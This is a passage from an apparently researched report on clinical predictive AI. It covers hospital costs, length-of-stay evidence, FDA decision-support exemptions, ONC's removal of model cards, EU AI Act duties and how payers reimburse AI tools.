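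The few available prices should be treated with caution. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean analysis of a tool that predicts deaths in intensive care, assumed a cost of about $890 per monitored admission. The tool's developer supplied this figure, basing it partly on fees for ordinary bedside monitoring. Ferrum Health, which sells software for governing medical AI, gives its annual licence fee as $345,000. It estimates the cost per model at $44,250 with its software and $202,000 without it, but these figures come from sales material and can't replace a hospital's own accounts.

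Small hospitals struggle partly because they spread the licence fee over fewer patients. If Hartford, with about 105,000 inpatient stays a year, paid $345,000, the cost would be about $3.30 per stay. At a hospital with 1,000 stays, the same fee would be $345 per stay. Even with a 90% discount, the small hospital would pay about ten times as much per stay as Hartford. Validation is also harder for small hospitals, because testing a model for 25 beds takes many of the same steps as testing it for 800, and they have fewer past cases to test it on.

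Healthcare Dive reports that in the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally. The American Hospital Association, in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025), warns executives that smaller and independent hospitals face growing competitive pressure as they fall behind in using predictive AI. That warning could lead them to buy tools before they can afford to test them. Sharing the testing would probably be safer, and the American College of Radiology already runs a registry that collects results for certain AI tools from many hospitals and reports back to each one.

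### Do the tools free beds or staff time?

One of the more detailed estimates for a tool with explanations comes from Hartford. Na and colleagues, who include hospital employees and a consultant, compared 15 units that fully used the tool in early 2023 with 12 that had not yet fully adopted it. They measured average length of stay from mid-January to mid-April in three successive years, excluding patients who died or went to a hospice.

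| Average stay in days | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units fully using the tool in 2023 | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| 12 comparison units | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

From 2021 to 2023, stays grew by 0.89 days in the comparison units and by 0.22 days in the units with the tool. The tool's estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 0.67 days per patient. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that stays in both groups would have grown equally without the tool.

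The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In the units with the tool, stays fell by only 0.12 days between 2022 and 2023, so most of the estimated benefit comes from stays getting longer in the comparison units. The network had not assigned units at random. If the comparison units received sicker patients in 2023, or had more trouble finding nursing-home places for them, the estimate would overstate the tool's benefit. The estimate could also be too low, because some doctors in the comparison units had access to the predictions. Every unit with the tool also had the SHAP charts, so it is impossible to tell what the explanations contributed.

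The financial projection is less certain still. Multiplying 0.67 days by 49,424 patients a year gives about 33,000 bed-days. Na and colleagues estimated that leaving those beds empty would save $55 million, at an average direct cost of $1,661 a day. If the beds were all filled instead, about 6,650 more patients would bring in $72 million after the direct costs of their care. An earlier before-and-after estimate from the pilot at one hospital was about $711,000 a year.

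An empty bed saves its average daily cost only if the hospital can spend less on staff or supplies. Wang and Wang make the same point about staff time. In three Taiwanese hospitals, a language model that drafted nurses' handover notes saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month and cost roughly $1,900 to $2,500 a month to operate. They did not count the value of those hours as a budget saving. The nurses may have spent the time with patients, which is a benefit but doesn't pay for the software.

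Stronger evidence comes from a trial of CONCERN, a system that uses patterns in nurses' notes to warn that a patient may be deteriorating. It marks each patient green, yellow or red. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to CONCERN or usual care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others. Liu, summarising the trial of 60,893 hospital encounters, reports that stays were also about a tenth shorter. A tool designed to find patients in danger can therefore also free beds, perhaps because staff treat problems before they become serious.

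Hospital managers may not know how many beds a length-of-stay prediction will free, even when the prediction is accurate. An error of one day matters most to them when the unit is full. Garber and Okhrin (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intensive Care Unit Length-of-Stay Prediction*, argue that the usual accuracy measures give too little insight into the effect on beds, and they use simulations of intensive-care beds instead.

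### The dispute over bed pressure

Clinicians may object that identifying patients who could leave puts pressure on them to discharge people too early. They have more reason to object if the hospital bought the tool to free beds but presents it to them as a safety tool. Hartford's software both warns of deaths and identifies likely discharges. The network's leadership and finance departments estimated the gain from shorter stays at the pilot hospital before expanding the programme, and the network also evaluates units on length of stay. Doctors who hear mainly about the red alerts would not fully understand why the hospital wants them to use the software.

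Managers can reply that keeping a patient in hospital is also dangerous. *Development and validation of a machine learning model integrated with the clinical workflow for inpatient discharge date prediction* cites evidence that long stays increase the risk of infections, pressure ulcers and poor nutrition. A full ward also leaves patients waiting in the emergency department. Studies have linked long waits for a bed to higher mortality, and some people leave a crowded department before a doctor has seen them. The clinician at the bedside sees the patient who might go home too early, but the manager is also responsible for the patients waiting for a bed.

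This is a good argument when someone urgently needs the bed and the current patient no longer needs hospital care. It is much weaker if the hospital fills the bed with a profitable planned admission. The projected $72 million at Hartford counts the revenue from additional patients without distinguishing between these cases. To defend a discharge tool on safety grounds, a hospital should measure waiting times and deaths among emergency patients, as well as readmissions and deaths among those it sends home.

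Among patients who left Hartford before the tool went into use, those the model gave a green alert were about three percentage points less likely to be readmitted within 30 days than those without one. Doctors had chosen when to discharge these patients without seeing the alerts. The result suggests that the model can recognise patients who are fairly safe to send home, but it doesn't show what happens when a doctor discharges someone a day earlier because of an alert.

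Managers can also plan for beds without singling out individual patients. *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts of total discharges. If a hospital expects too few discharges, it can arrange to move patients with simpler needs to neighbouring hospitals before the emergency department fills up. Such a forecast puts less pressure on the doctor deciding about an individual patient, but an intensive care coordinator cannot use it to choose which patient to move tonight.

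If the hospital does use individual predictions, managers have to tell clinicians when bed pressure has influenced the alerts, such as when the hospital chose a low alert threshold because the wards were full. A SHAP chart won't show this, even though it can show that a patient's steady oxygen level raised the predicted chance of discharge.

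## What regulators require, and where they disagree

Patients cannot examine the software that predicts how long they will need a bed, and the hospitals that buy it may know little more about how it works. California's attorney general asked hospitals about their decision tools, and the California Department of Justice (2026) reported the answers in a letter to the federal government. Many hospitals said that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information about their models secret.

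The case for regulation starts with doctors' limited information about the model. A doctor who overrules one bad prediction cannot tell whether the model underestimates risk for a whole group of patients. A hospital may discover this by testing, but it cannot make the developer correct the model for everyone else. A public authority can demand the developer's records, review them on behalf of people who will never have access to them, and order a correction.

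Regulators disagree about who should review clinical decision support tools. In the United States, the FDA does not regulate some tools if health professionals can review the basis for the tools' advice. ONC (for a time called ASTP/ONC) is now dropping its requirement that developers disclose facts about their models to customers. The European Union gives duties to both the developer and the hospital.

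### Which tools the FDA exempts

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if the software meets four criteria. Developers can sell such software without FDA clearance or approval. The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Unlike the criteria, the guidance does not legally bind the agency or developers.

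| What the software must do | Example that can meet the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment | A tool that uses a single blood glucose result | A tool that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | A tool that matches a diagnosis to treatment guidelines | A tool that uses genetic variants with no established relevance to its advice |
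| Support a health professional or give them recommendations | A ranked list of treatments for an abnormal heart rhythm | An insulin calculator for patients |
| Let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendations | A list of kidney failure treatments that shows how the patient matches the guidelines | A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without properly disclosing its inputs |

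Whether software is a device often depends on whether it analyzes a measurement or a pattern. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs from separate appointments. One of its examples of a device is software that reads hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements from a patient's record and alerts staff when the patient deteriorates.

By that reasoning, the intensive-care tool that Hummel and colleagues describe would probably count as a device in the United States, because its model uses vital signs measured repeatedly over hours and days. A better explanation would not change this, since the software must meet all four criteria to be exempt.

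### What the professional must be able to review

The criterion on independent review brings explainability into American device law. It is meant to ensure that professionals can use the software's advice but rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state what the tool is for, who should use it and for which patients. The FDA also recommends listing the inputs and explaining in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.

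Doctors also need a plain account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method (such as an expert panel or machine learning), the patients whose data they used, and the results of clinical studies. Doctors can then judge whether the results are likely to hold for their own patients. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected input. The FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers may take another approach if it also allows independent review.

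Two of the agency's examples differ mainly in what the doctor can look up. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool can be exempt because it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression tool names its inputs but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

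The mammogram tool in the table fails in more ways. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs. But a doctor cannot tell exactly what information it took from the record, or whether the developers tested it on data separate from the training data. The doctor also cannot see how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

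A feature attribution such as SHAP could supply only the last of these. Most of what the FDA wants is the same for every patient and is closer to a model card than to an explanation of one prediction. An opaque model with thorough documentation could therefore qualify, whereas a tool with a clear SHAP chart but no account of its validation probably would not.

This emphasis suits clinicians who want to decide once whether to trust a tool, like the antidepressant prescribers in Jacobs and colleagues' study. But the mammogram example suggests that a commercial developer might lose the exemption by replacing the chart of contributing factors with a page about validation, as Jacobs and colleagues did.

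The 2026 guidance adds that, to avoid overloading the professional, developers should put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available. Hospital staff in Van Dort and colleagues' review asked for much the same layout.

The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, records an official saying that the agency has no specific recommendations on the type of usability testing. The FDA may ask for test results if it doubts that a tool qualifies. A developer can therefore decide that doctors are able to review the advice without having to show that reviewing it has helped any doctor catch an error.

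At the same briefing, the official said that a tool based on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review, but he did not say whether a written rationale would be enough. A rationale alone seems a poor basis for an exemption, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. However, a doctor can check a named guideline or a cited study even if the model's internal calculation remains unknown. Validation may be the harder problem, because a developer can test a sepsis score on past patients, but a general assistant may receive questions that nobody anticipated.

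### Urgent advice

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the review criterion, however much it discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also expects automation bias to increase when people have to act quickly, so they may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. Its examples of devices include a sepsis alarm, a tool that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre, and another that indicates when to give an antidote for digoxin poisoning.

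No fixed number of hours makes advice urgent. The FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to estimate the risk of future heart attacks and similar events, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Asked about this example in March, the FDA official said the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. He added that some other tools that predict harm within 24 hours could still meet the criterion.

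He also said that use in acute care, or on intensive-care patients, does not by itself make software a device. An alert can also be exempt if the professional has time to consider the basis for it. This allows for differences between decisions, but makes it harder for developers to predict whether their software will count as a device. A hospital may also be unable to tell from the screen whether the FDA has reviewed a score.

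### Single recommendations

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid enforcement, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley's commentary on the January changes. A developer could therefore have reason to add a second option even when doctors would seriously consider only one.

The FDA now accepts a single recommendation in some cases. It still considers that a specific output or directive fails the criterion on recommendations, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Examples include a tool that recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use, and one that directs a patient with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon. The policy also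 covers a single risk score where giving one is clinically appropriate.

Cooley describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", but the FDA has only chosen not to enforce its device rules and could reverse that decision without a new law. The guidance gives examples but no general test of when only one option is appropriate. A developer might see only one appropriate antibiotic where an infection specialist sees three. If the software shows only one, the doctor has no alternatives on the screen to compare, so the basis of the recommendation becomes more important.

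### How the exemption affects design

Developers who want to avoid device regulation have a reason to disclose more. They can identify a tool's inputs, publish its validation results and warn about missing data, all of which could help a doctor. They can also change what the tool does, and some changes could make it less useful.

The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning and it relies on clinical characteristics and published evidence. It does intend to regulate software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation or hospital stay and prompt immediate action. A company could avoid regulation by building the first product instead of the second, or by leaving hourly measurements out of a warning tool, even though those measurements may contain the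 earliest sign that a patient is getting worse.

A company could also describe an urgent warning as a general risk score. The criteria depend on intended use, but a nurse who sees a very high score may treat it as urgent however the product is labeled. The FDA can challenge an implausible description, but only if it knows the product exists.

Cooley objects that doctors make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair. There is evidence of automation bias in medicine, including the mammogram experiment described earlier, but that experiment doesn't establish that urgency makes the bias worse.

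The exemption may also rely too much on doctors. Software must make review possible, but a doctor with 20 minutes per appointment may never open the study reports. The FDA's approach works only if at least some professionals read what developers disclose. ONC, part of the same government department, came to doubt that they read it.

### What the model card rule required

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has certified electronic record systems since 2010. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare programmes for exchanging health data. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023), 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals used certified systems.

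ONC used this reach in its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

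People came to call this disclosure a model card. It resembles a nutrition label and, unlike a SHAP chart, does not explain a particular patient's score. A hospital could use it to see whether the developer had tested a model on patients like its own. The rule probably applied to a large share of the models in use, since most US hospitals with predictive AI get models from their record-system vendor.

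### The case for and against removing it

In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule. It would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all model card requirements, according to a summary of the proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the proposal would also remove risk-management duties, and that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's position on deregulating AI.

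California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered each of ONC's reasons in a February 2026 letter. ONC had argued that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for the cards, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had used even one attribute. His department replied that hospitals wanted clear information from vendors and struggled without it. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

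Neither side had good evidence about whether hospitals used the model cards. People may rate information as important and still not read it, and members of a coalition that promotes model cards are likely to favour them. The attorney general's inquiry began in 2022, before the federal cards existed, so the hospitals' answers are better evidence that they needed information than that the cards supplied it. But the requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, so the lack of published evidence does not show that hospital committees were ignoring the cards.

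ONC also argued that the savings and benefits it had expected from HTI-1 had not appeared, and that no published research showed the rule had improved how AI was evaluated or used. The attorney general answered that if hospitals found the cards difficult to use, ONC should improve them. He added that vendors can also give misleading information. In 2024, Texas settled with a health AI developer that the state's attorney general had accused of making false claims about its products. This case supports checking what vendors disclose, because a false model card could be worse than having no card.

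According to ONC, record-system vendors considered it "unacceptable" that technology companies selling similar AI outside certified systems did not have the same duties. The complaint has some force, because a hospital needs the same information about a sepsis model whoever sells it. Relaxing the vendors' duties would remove the inequality, but the attorney general objected to reducing transparency to the "lowest common denominator". Extending the duties to the other companies would also remove it, but certification does not give ONC power over companies that stay outside it.

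ONC also argued that fewer duties would encourage innovation. The attorney general replied that ONC had considered only the burden on developers, and that hospitals would have to do more. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health care. Its rules require hospitals and doctors to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs measuring race, national origin, sex, age or disability. A hospital can't easily do this if it doesn't know a model's inputs.

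The letter also describes cases of bias that a list of inputs might not reveal. A study published in *Science* in 2019 examined an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using past health costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A card that clearly described the predicted outcome could have led a buyer to question the use of costs to measure need.

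In another case, the University of California San Francisco used an algorithm to predict which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. The hospital could find this only by tracking outcomes for its own patients, so model cards would complement local monitoring but could not replace it.

### The final rule

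ONC issued the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the office removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule was much less sweeping than the proposal but kept most of its main aims, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it kept the proposed removal of the model cards. The duties to provide the 31 attributes and manage risk end on 28 December 2026.

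HHS's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it can't be used to judge what the model cards cost. ONC argues in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time for customers' technological needs. It also expects easier certification to increase competition and give hospitals and doctors more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, welcomed ONC's adoption of several of its recommendations, but its short statement did not mention model cards.

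Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the subject opposed removing model cards. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams, who have more time than a doctor on a night shift. This seems the best answer to ONC. If doctors rarely open a model card during care, that is a good reason not to show it to them at the bedside, but a committee may still need it before buying the tool.

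ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But the FDA exempts many decision support tools from device regulation on the grounds that professionals can review the basis of their advice, and the model cards that ONC removed, partly because professionals do not read them, were a source of that information. Both the cards and the FDA's recommendations include the intended patients, the data behind the model and the validation results. Developers who want the FDA exemption still have to enable review, but they no longer have to give every customer the same 31 facts.

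Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this. A small independent hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to test models itself, so it could lose the most.

### Why the intensive-care tool is high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the FDA's exemption for tools whose advice a professional can review. If the Act classes a system as high-risk, its developer and the hospital that uses it must meet many duties, and explanations can help with some of them.

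Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, apply these rules to their own tool for intensive care coordinators. Two members of the team advise on the AI Act and helped a government during the negotiations. The team first concludes that the tool meets the Act's definition of an AI system because it infers predictions from data. Software that only follows rules written by people would not count. The exemption for research and development would not apply because the team intends clinicians to use the tool in practice.

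They then ask whether the tool needs a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. A system can need this mark under the Act if, for example, it is a medical device that an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine. The team finds it unclear whether the tool is a medical device, but thinks it would not need a notified body either way.

The other way is to appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that assess people's eligibility for healthcare services or help to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. The team concludes that the tool belongs on this list and says it is preparing in case the rules apply. Some listed systems can avoid high-risk duties if they only do preparatory work, but the team believes this tool cannot because it profiles individual patients, as EU data protection law defines profiling.

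Both conclusions are debatable. A short predicted stay can contribute to a patient losing an intensive-care bed, which is close to reducing a service, although one could say that the tool informs a medical judgement and does not evaluate eligibility. The claim that no notified body is needed looks weaker, because Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in a class that requires one.

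Who checks the developer's work depends on whether the tool is a medical device of the kind Rule 11 covers. If it is, an outside assessor has to examine it before hospitals can use it. On the team's reading, the company can instead assess its own tool and apply the CE mark, though Hummel and colleagues acknowledge that this partly puts a developer in the role of regulator.

### What the developer and the hospital must do

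Five articles of the Act matter most for the tool and its explanations. The provider is the company and the deployer is the hospital.

| Article | Who is responsible | Main duty | In the intensive-care unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify risks and reduce them | Reduce the danger that a clinician accepts a wrongly short predicted stay |
| 13, transparency | Provider | Let the deployer interpret the output and use it appropriately | Supply instructions and show which inputs influenced a prediction |
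| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Let the coordinator compare the prediction with the patient's condition and overrule it |
| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep logs | Train coordinators and give them authority to disagree with the tool |
| 27, fundamental rights | Deployer | Assess the effects on people's rights before first use | Consider whether some groups of patients could lose beds unfairly |

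Hummel and colleagues say the SHAP heatmap helps meet the duties in Articles 9, 13 and 14 because it may reduce uncritical reliance, help the hospital interpret predictions and let a coordinator question them. They accept that explanations alone will not satisfy the Act, since the company still needs technical documentation, good data, accuracy checks and a quality management system.

Hummel and colleagues relate the heatmap to the legal duties but don't test whether it fulfils them. A physician in Zurich dismissed a similar display as something for mathematicians. If coordinators can't read the heatmap either, the developer could list it as a safeguard without making the tool any safer. Hummel and colleagues themselves warn against "XAI-washing", in which a company uses explanations to justify an unsuitable system, and note that an explanation can give people unfounded trust.

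Article 26 gives the hospital duties that continue after installation. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. It must inform people when the system contributes to decisions about them. If it finds a risk, it must promptly tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool. An intensive care unit would therefore need a substitute workflow of the kind Joyce and colleagues recommend.

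Article 27 applies before launch and concerns groups of patients. It would cover the hospital as either a public body or a private organisation providing a public service. The hospital needs the provider's information about the system and its risks to make the assessment, so poor documentation would weaken it. A global explanation would probably help more here than the heatmap.

The Act does not require a particular explanation method or set a threshold for how certain a length-of-stay prediction must be before a coordinator uses it to move a patient. European standards bodies are writing more detailed requirements. Until those exist, a developer and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether five inputs over 15 hours are enough.

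Patients also have little direct influence. Under the Act, the provider and the deployer are expected to protect patients' interests, but patients are given no power to change how the tool works. Hummel and colleagues suggest that explanations adapted to patients could help them discuss a decision with a clinician. Many intensive care patients are too ill for such a conversation, so relatives would often have to take part.

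The start dates for these duties have been in dispute. The Act came into force in August 2024 and originally set August 2026 as the start date for most Annex III systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those duties until December 2027 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. The tool's legal class therefore affects what its duties are, when they apply and who assesses it.

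## What payers want before they pay

A regulator's approval lets a company sell a tool but does not oblige anyone to buy it. Payers such as Medicare, private insurers and national health services fund many kinds of care from limited budgets. They therefore argue that money spent on a tool, or on the care it triggers, must improve health at least as much as the same money would if spent elsewhere.

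The care that a tool triggers can cost more than the software. In the hypothetical example used earlier, a tool flags 135 of 1,000 patients leaving intensive care, 40 of whom would need to return. Suppose the tool costs £50 for each of the 1,000 patients, and staff keep every flagged patient for an extra day at £1,000. The software costs £50,000 and the extra days cost £135,000. If those days prevent ten readmissions at £8,000 each, the net cost is £105,000.

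Health economists often measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. If the patients gain five QALYs in total, the tool costs £21,000 per QALY. If the extra days prevent only five readmissions and gain 2.5 QALYs, the cost rises to £58,000 per QALY, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England, long treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the limit of good value. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The tool would probably pass on the first set of figures and fail on the second. American law bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers, so Medicare controls spending mainly through its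 payment rates and its rules on use.

### Four ways to pay

| Route | What the payer buys | What it rewards | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fee for each use | One analysis for one patient | Using the tool on more patients | Use where it adds little |
| Bundled hospital rate | A whole stay or visit, including any software | Tools that lower the hospital's own costs | Hospitals neglect tools whose savings go to someone else |
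| Payment for outcomes | A measured result, such as better blood pressure | Tools that help to reach the target | Clinics prefer patients who are likely to do well |
| Purchase by a national health service | A licence or contract covering many patients | Low prices and savings within the service | Slow or uneven adoption |

A separate fee can change practice quickly. For years, software that measures plaque (fatty deposits in heart arteries) on CT scans had only a temporary billing code and limited insurance cover. Commercial insurers began to cover it more widely in October 2025, and it received a permanent code in January 2026. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that the analysis then rose from 1.90% of claims for these scans in the last quarter of 2025 to 7.09% in the second quarter of 2026. The number of sites billing for it grew from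 345 to 865.

These figures are counts of bills from MedScout, which sells market data to device companies. They don't show whether patients became healthier or how many of the new analyses influenced treatment. A payer could see the rise as better access to a useful test or as the start of overuse.

Medicare pays hospitals a bundled rate for most inpatient stays, a single amount based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. If a tool shortens a stay, the hospital, not Medicare, keeps the saving, at least until Medicare adjusts its rates. The payer may even spend more if the hospital fills the emptied bed with another patient. At Hartford HealthCare, the projected $72 million gain from doing this would have come largely from payers. That might be money well spent if the new patients needed care urgently, but it isn't a saving for the health system.

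Payment for outcomes comes closest to the payers' own argument. Medicare is testing it for chronic disease in a programme called ACCESS. *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), an account of Medicare's plans for software on the policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy, explains that ACCESS makes recurring payments for technology-supported care and reduces them if patients miss defined health goals. The payer doesn't need to decide what an algorithm is worth, or whether anyone can explain it. This method suits intensive care less well, because deaths and readmissions depend heavily on how sick the patients were to begin with.

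Accountable care organisations also have a reason to buy tools even when payers don't pay a separate fee for their use. These groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of the saving if their Medicare patients cost less than expected. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reports that 75% of the 476 groups in its main programme earned a share of savings in 2024, while Medicare saved about $2.5 billion net. The saving is relative to projected spending, so it depends on how accurate the projection was.

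### Medicare's policy in late 2026

Medicare has no single price for clinical AI, and a permanent billing code doesn't guarantee payment. Hall (2026) notes in *The Reading Room Podcast* that the FDA has cleared hundreds of radiology algorithms but only a few have permanent codes.

Medicare is especially reluctant to pay twice for the same work. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola says a key reason CMS resists paying for software that helps find lung nodules is that it may duplicate existing codes. A radiologist already receives a fee for looking for them. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026), she explains that algorithms that produce a new measurement have had more success with reimbursement in hospital outpatient care. By the same reasoning,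 a payer is unlikely to pay extra for an explanation, since a clinician's fee already covers weighing evidence.

For inpatients, the bundled rate normally has to cover the cost of software, but Medicare can pay a temporary supplement for a costly new technology. In August 2026, Aidoc announced that CMS had approved this supplement for its software that checks body CT scans for a range of urgent findings, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

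CMS needs a cost per case to set a supplement. This is hard to calculate when hospitals pay by subscription, because a fixed fee costs less per patient at a busier hospital. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, CMS asked for comments on the right method, including whether to update the calculation each year with the latest subscriber numbers.

CMS is also closing a route to the supplement that relied on the FDA. According to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), CMS accepted a special FDA pathway in place of proof that a technology was new and substantially improved care, so the company only had to show that the technology was expensive. The Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026) dates the change to 1 October 2027. Companies seeking the supplement will then have to give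 Medicare their own evidence of clinical improvement.

In July 2026 CMS proposed a broader policy for hospital outpatients, which would create a payment category called Software as a Medical Service. *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, in Becker's, describes this as software that uses algorithms to analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. The category would exclude ordinary hospital IT and modules of the record system, so hospitals would receive no separate fee for many of the predictive models they get from their record-system vendors.

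The proposal covers 36 billing codes, including codes for software that assesses fracture risk, ECGs and retinal images. CMS would move 21 separately paid codes into temporary payment groups at close to their 2026 rates. The American College of Radiology's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System Proposed Rule* gives the example of $150.50 for dividing a scan into three-dimensional anatomical parts.

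CMS calls the arrangement interim because it has no settled way to value an algorithm. Discoveries in Health Policy explains that Medicare built its outpatient rates around staff time, equipment and supplies, but the main cost of this software may be a licence. Some vendors charge the hospital for each use, and CMS worries that this "per-click" fee may look like a cost and also encourage more use of the software. CMS asked whether to pay less for software when a patient receives several services together. It also considered including more software in the payment for the main service, but held back because patients might lose access.

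CMS finalized the 2027 outpatient payment rule in early November, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (2026). Hospitals should base their 2027 budgets on the final fees, since the July figures were only proposals.

### How England decides

The NHS pays for care from taxes, and its hospitals usually buy software from their own budgets. NICE advises them through health technology assessment, a formal comparison of a technology's benefits and costs with those of the alternatives. For promising tools with little evidence, NICE can carry out an early value assessment and recommend use while the NHS collects more data.

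In January 2025 NICE recommended four AI tools on these terms to help staff find fractures on X-rays in urgent care. In September 2023 it had said that AI for reading chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer should be used only in research, because there was too little evidence of benefit. Both kinds of software mark suspicious areas on an image, so a visible explanation was not enough to secure a recommendation.

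An early value assessment does not oblige hospitals to buy the tool. A hospital may agree that a tool is good value for the NHS and still lack the money, particularly if the savings will appear in another budget. In its ten-year health plan of July 2025, the government promised to give some devices, diagnostic tests and digital products the funding guarantee that recommended medicines already have. This would make adoption more even, but it would also make a mistaken recommendation more expensive.

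### What evidence payers ask for

Payers need to know whether a tool is accurate, whether it changes what clinicians do, whether patients benefit and what the change costs. Good results on one question don't guarantee good results on the next. In the Berlin transplant experiment, for instance, a fairly accurate model did not improve the doctors' estimates.

Few authorised AI devices come with evidence about patient outcomes. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) describes a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them forward in time. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

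The count doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices fail to help. Some take measurements or improve images, and demanding a trial of death rates for each one would be unreasonable. The count could also miss trials that were unregistered or used an earlier product name. But payers can't treat authorisation as proof of benefit. They may know even less about decision support that the FDA exempts from device regulation, because those tools wouldn't appear among authorised devices.

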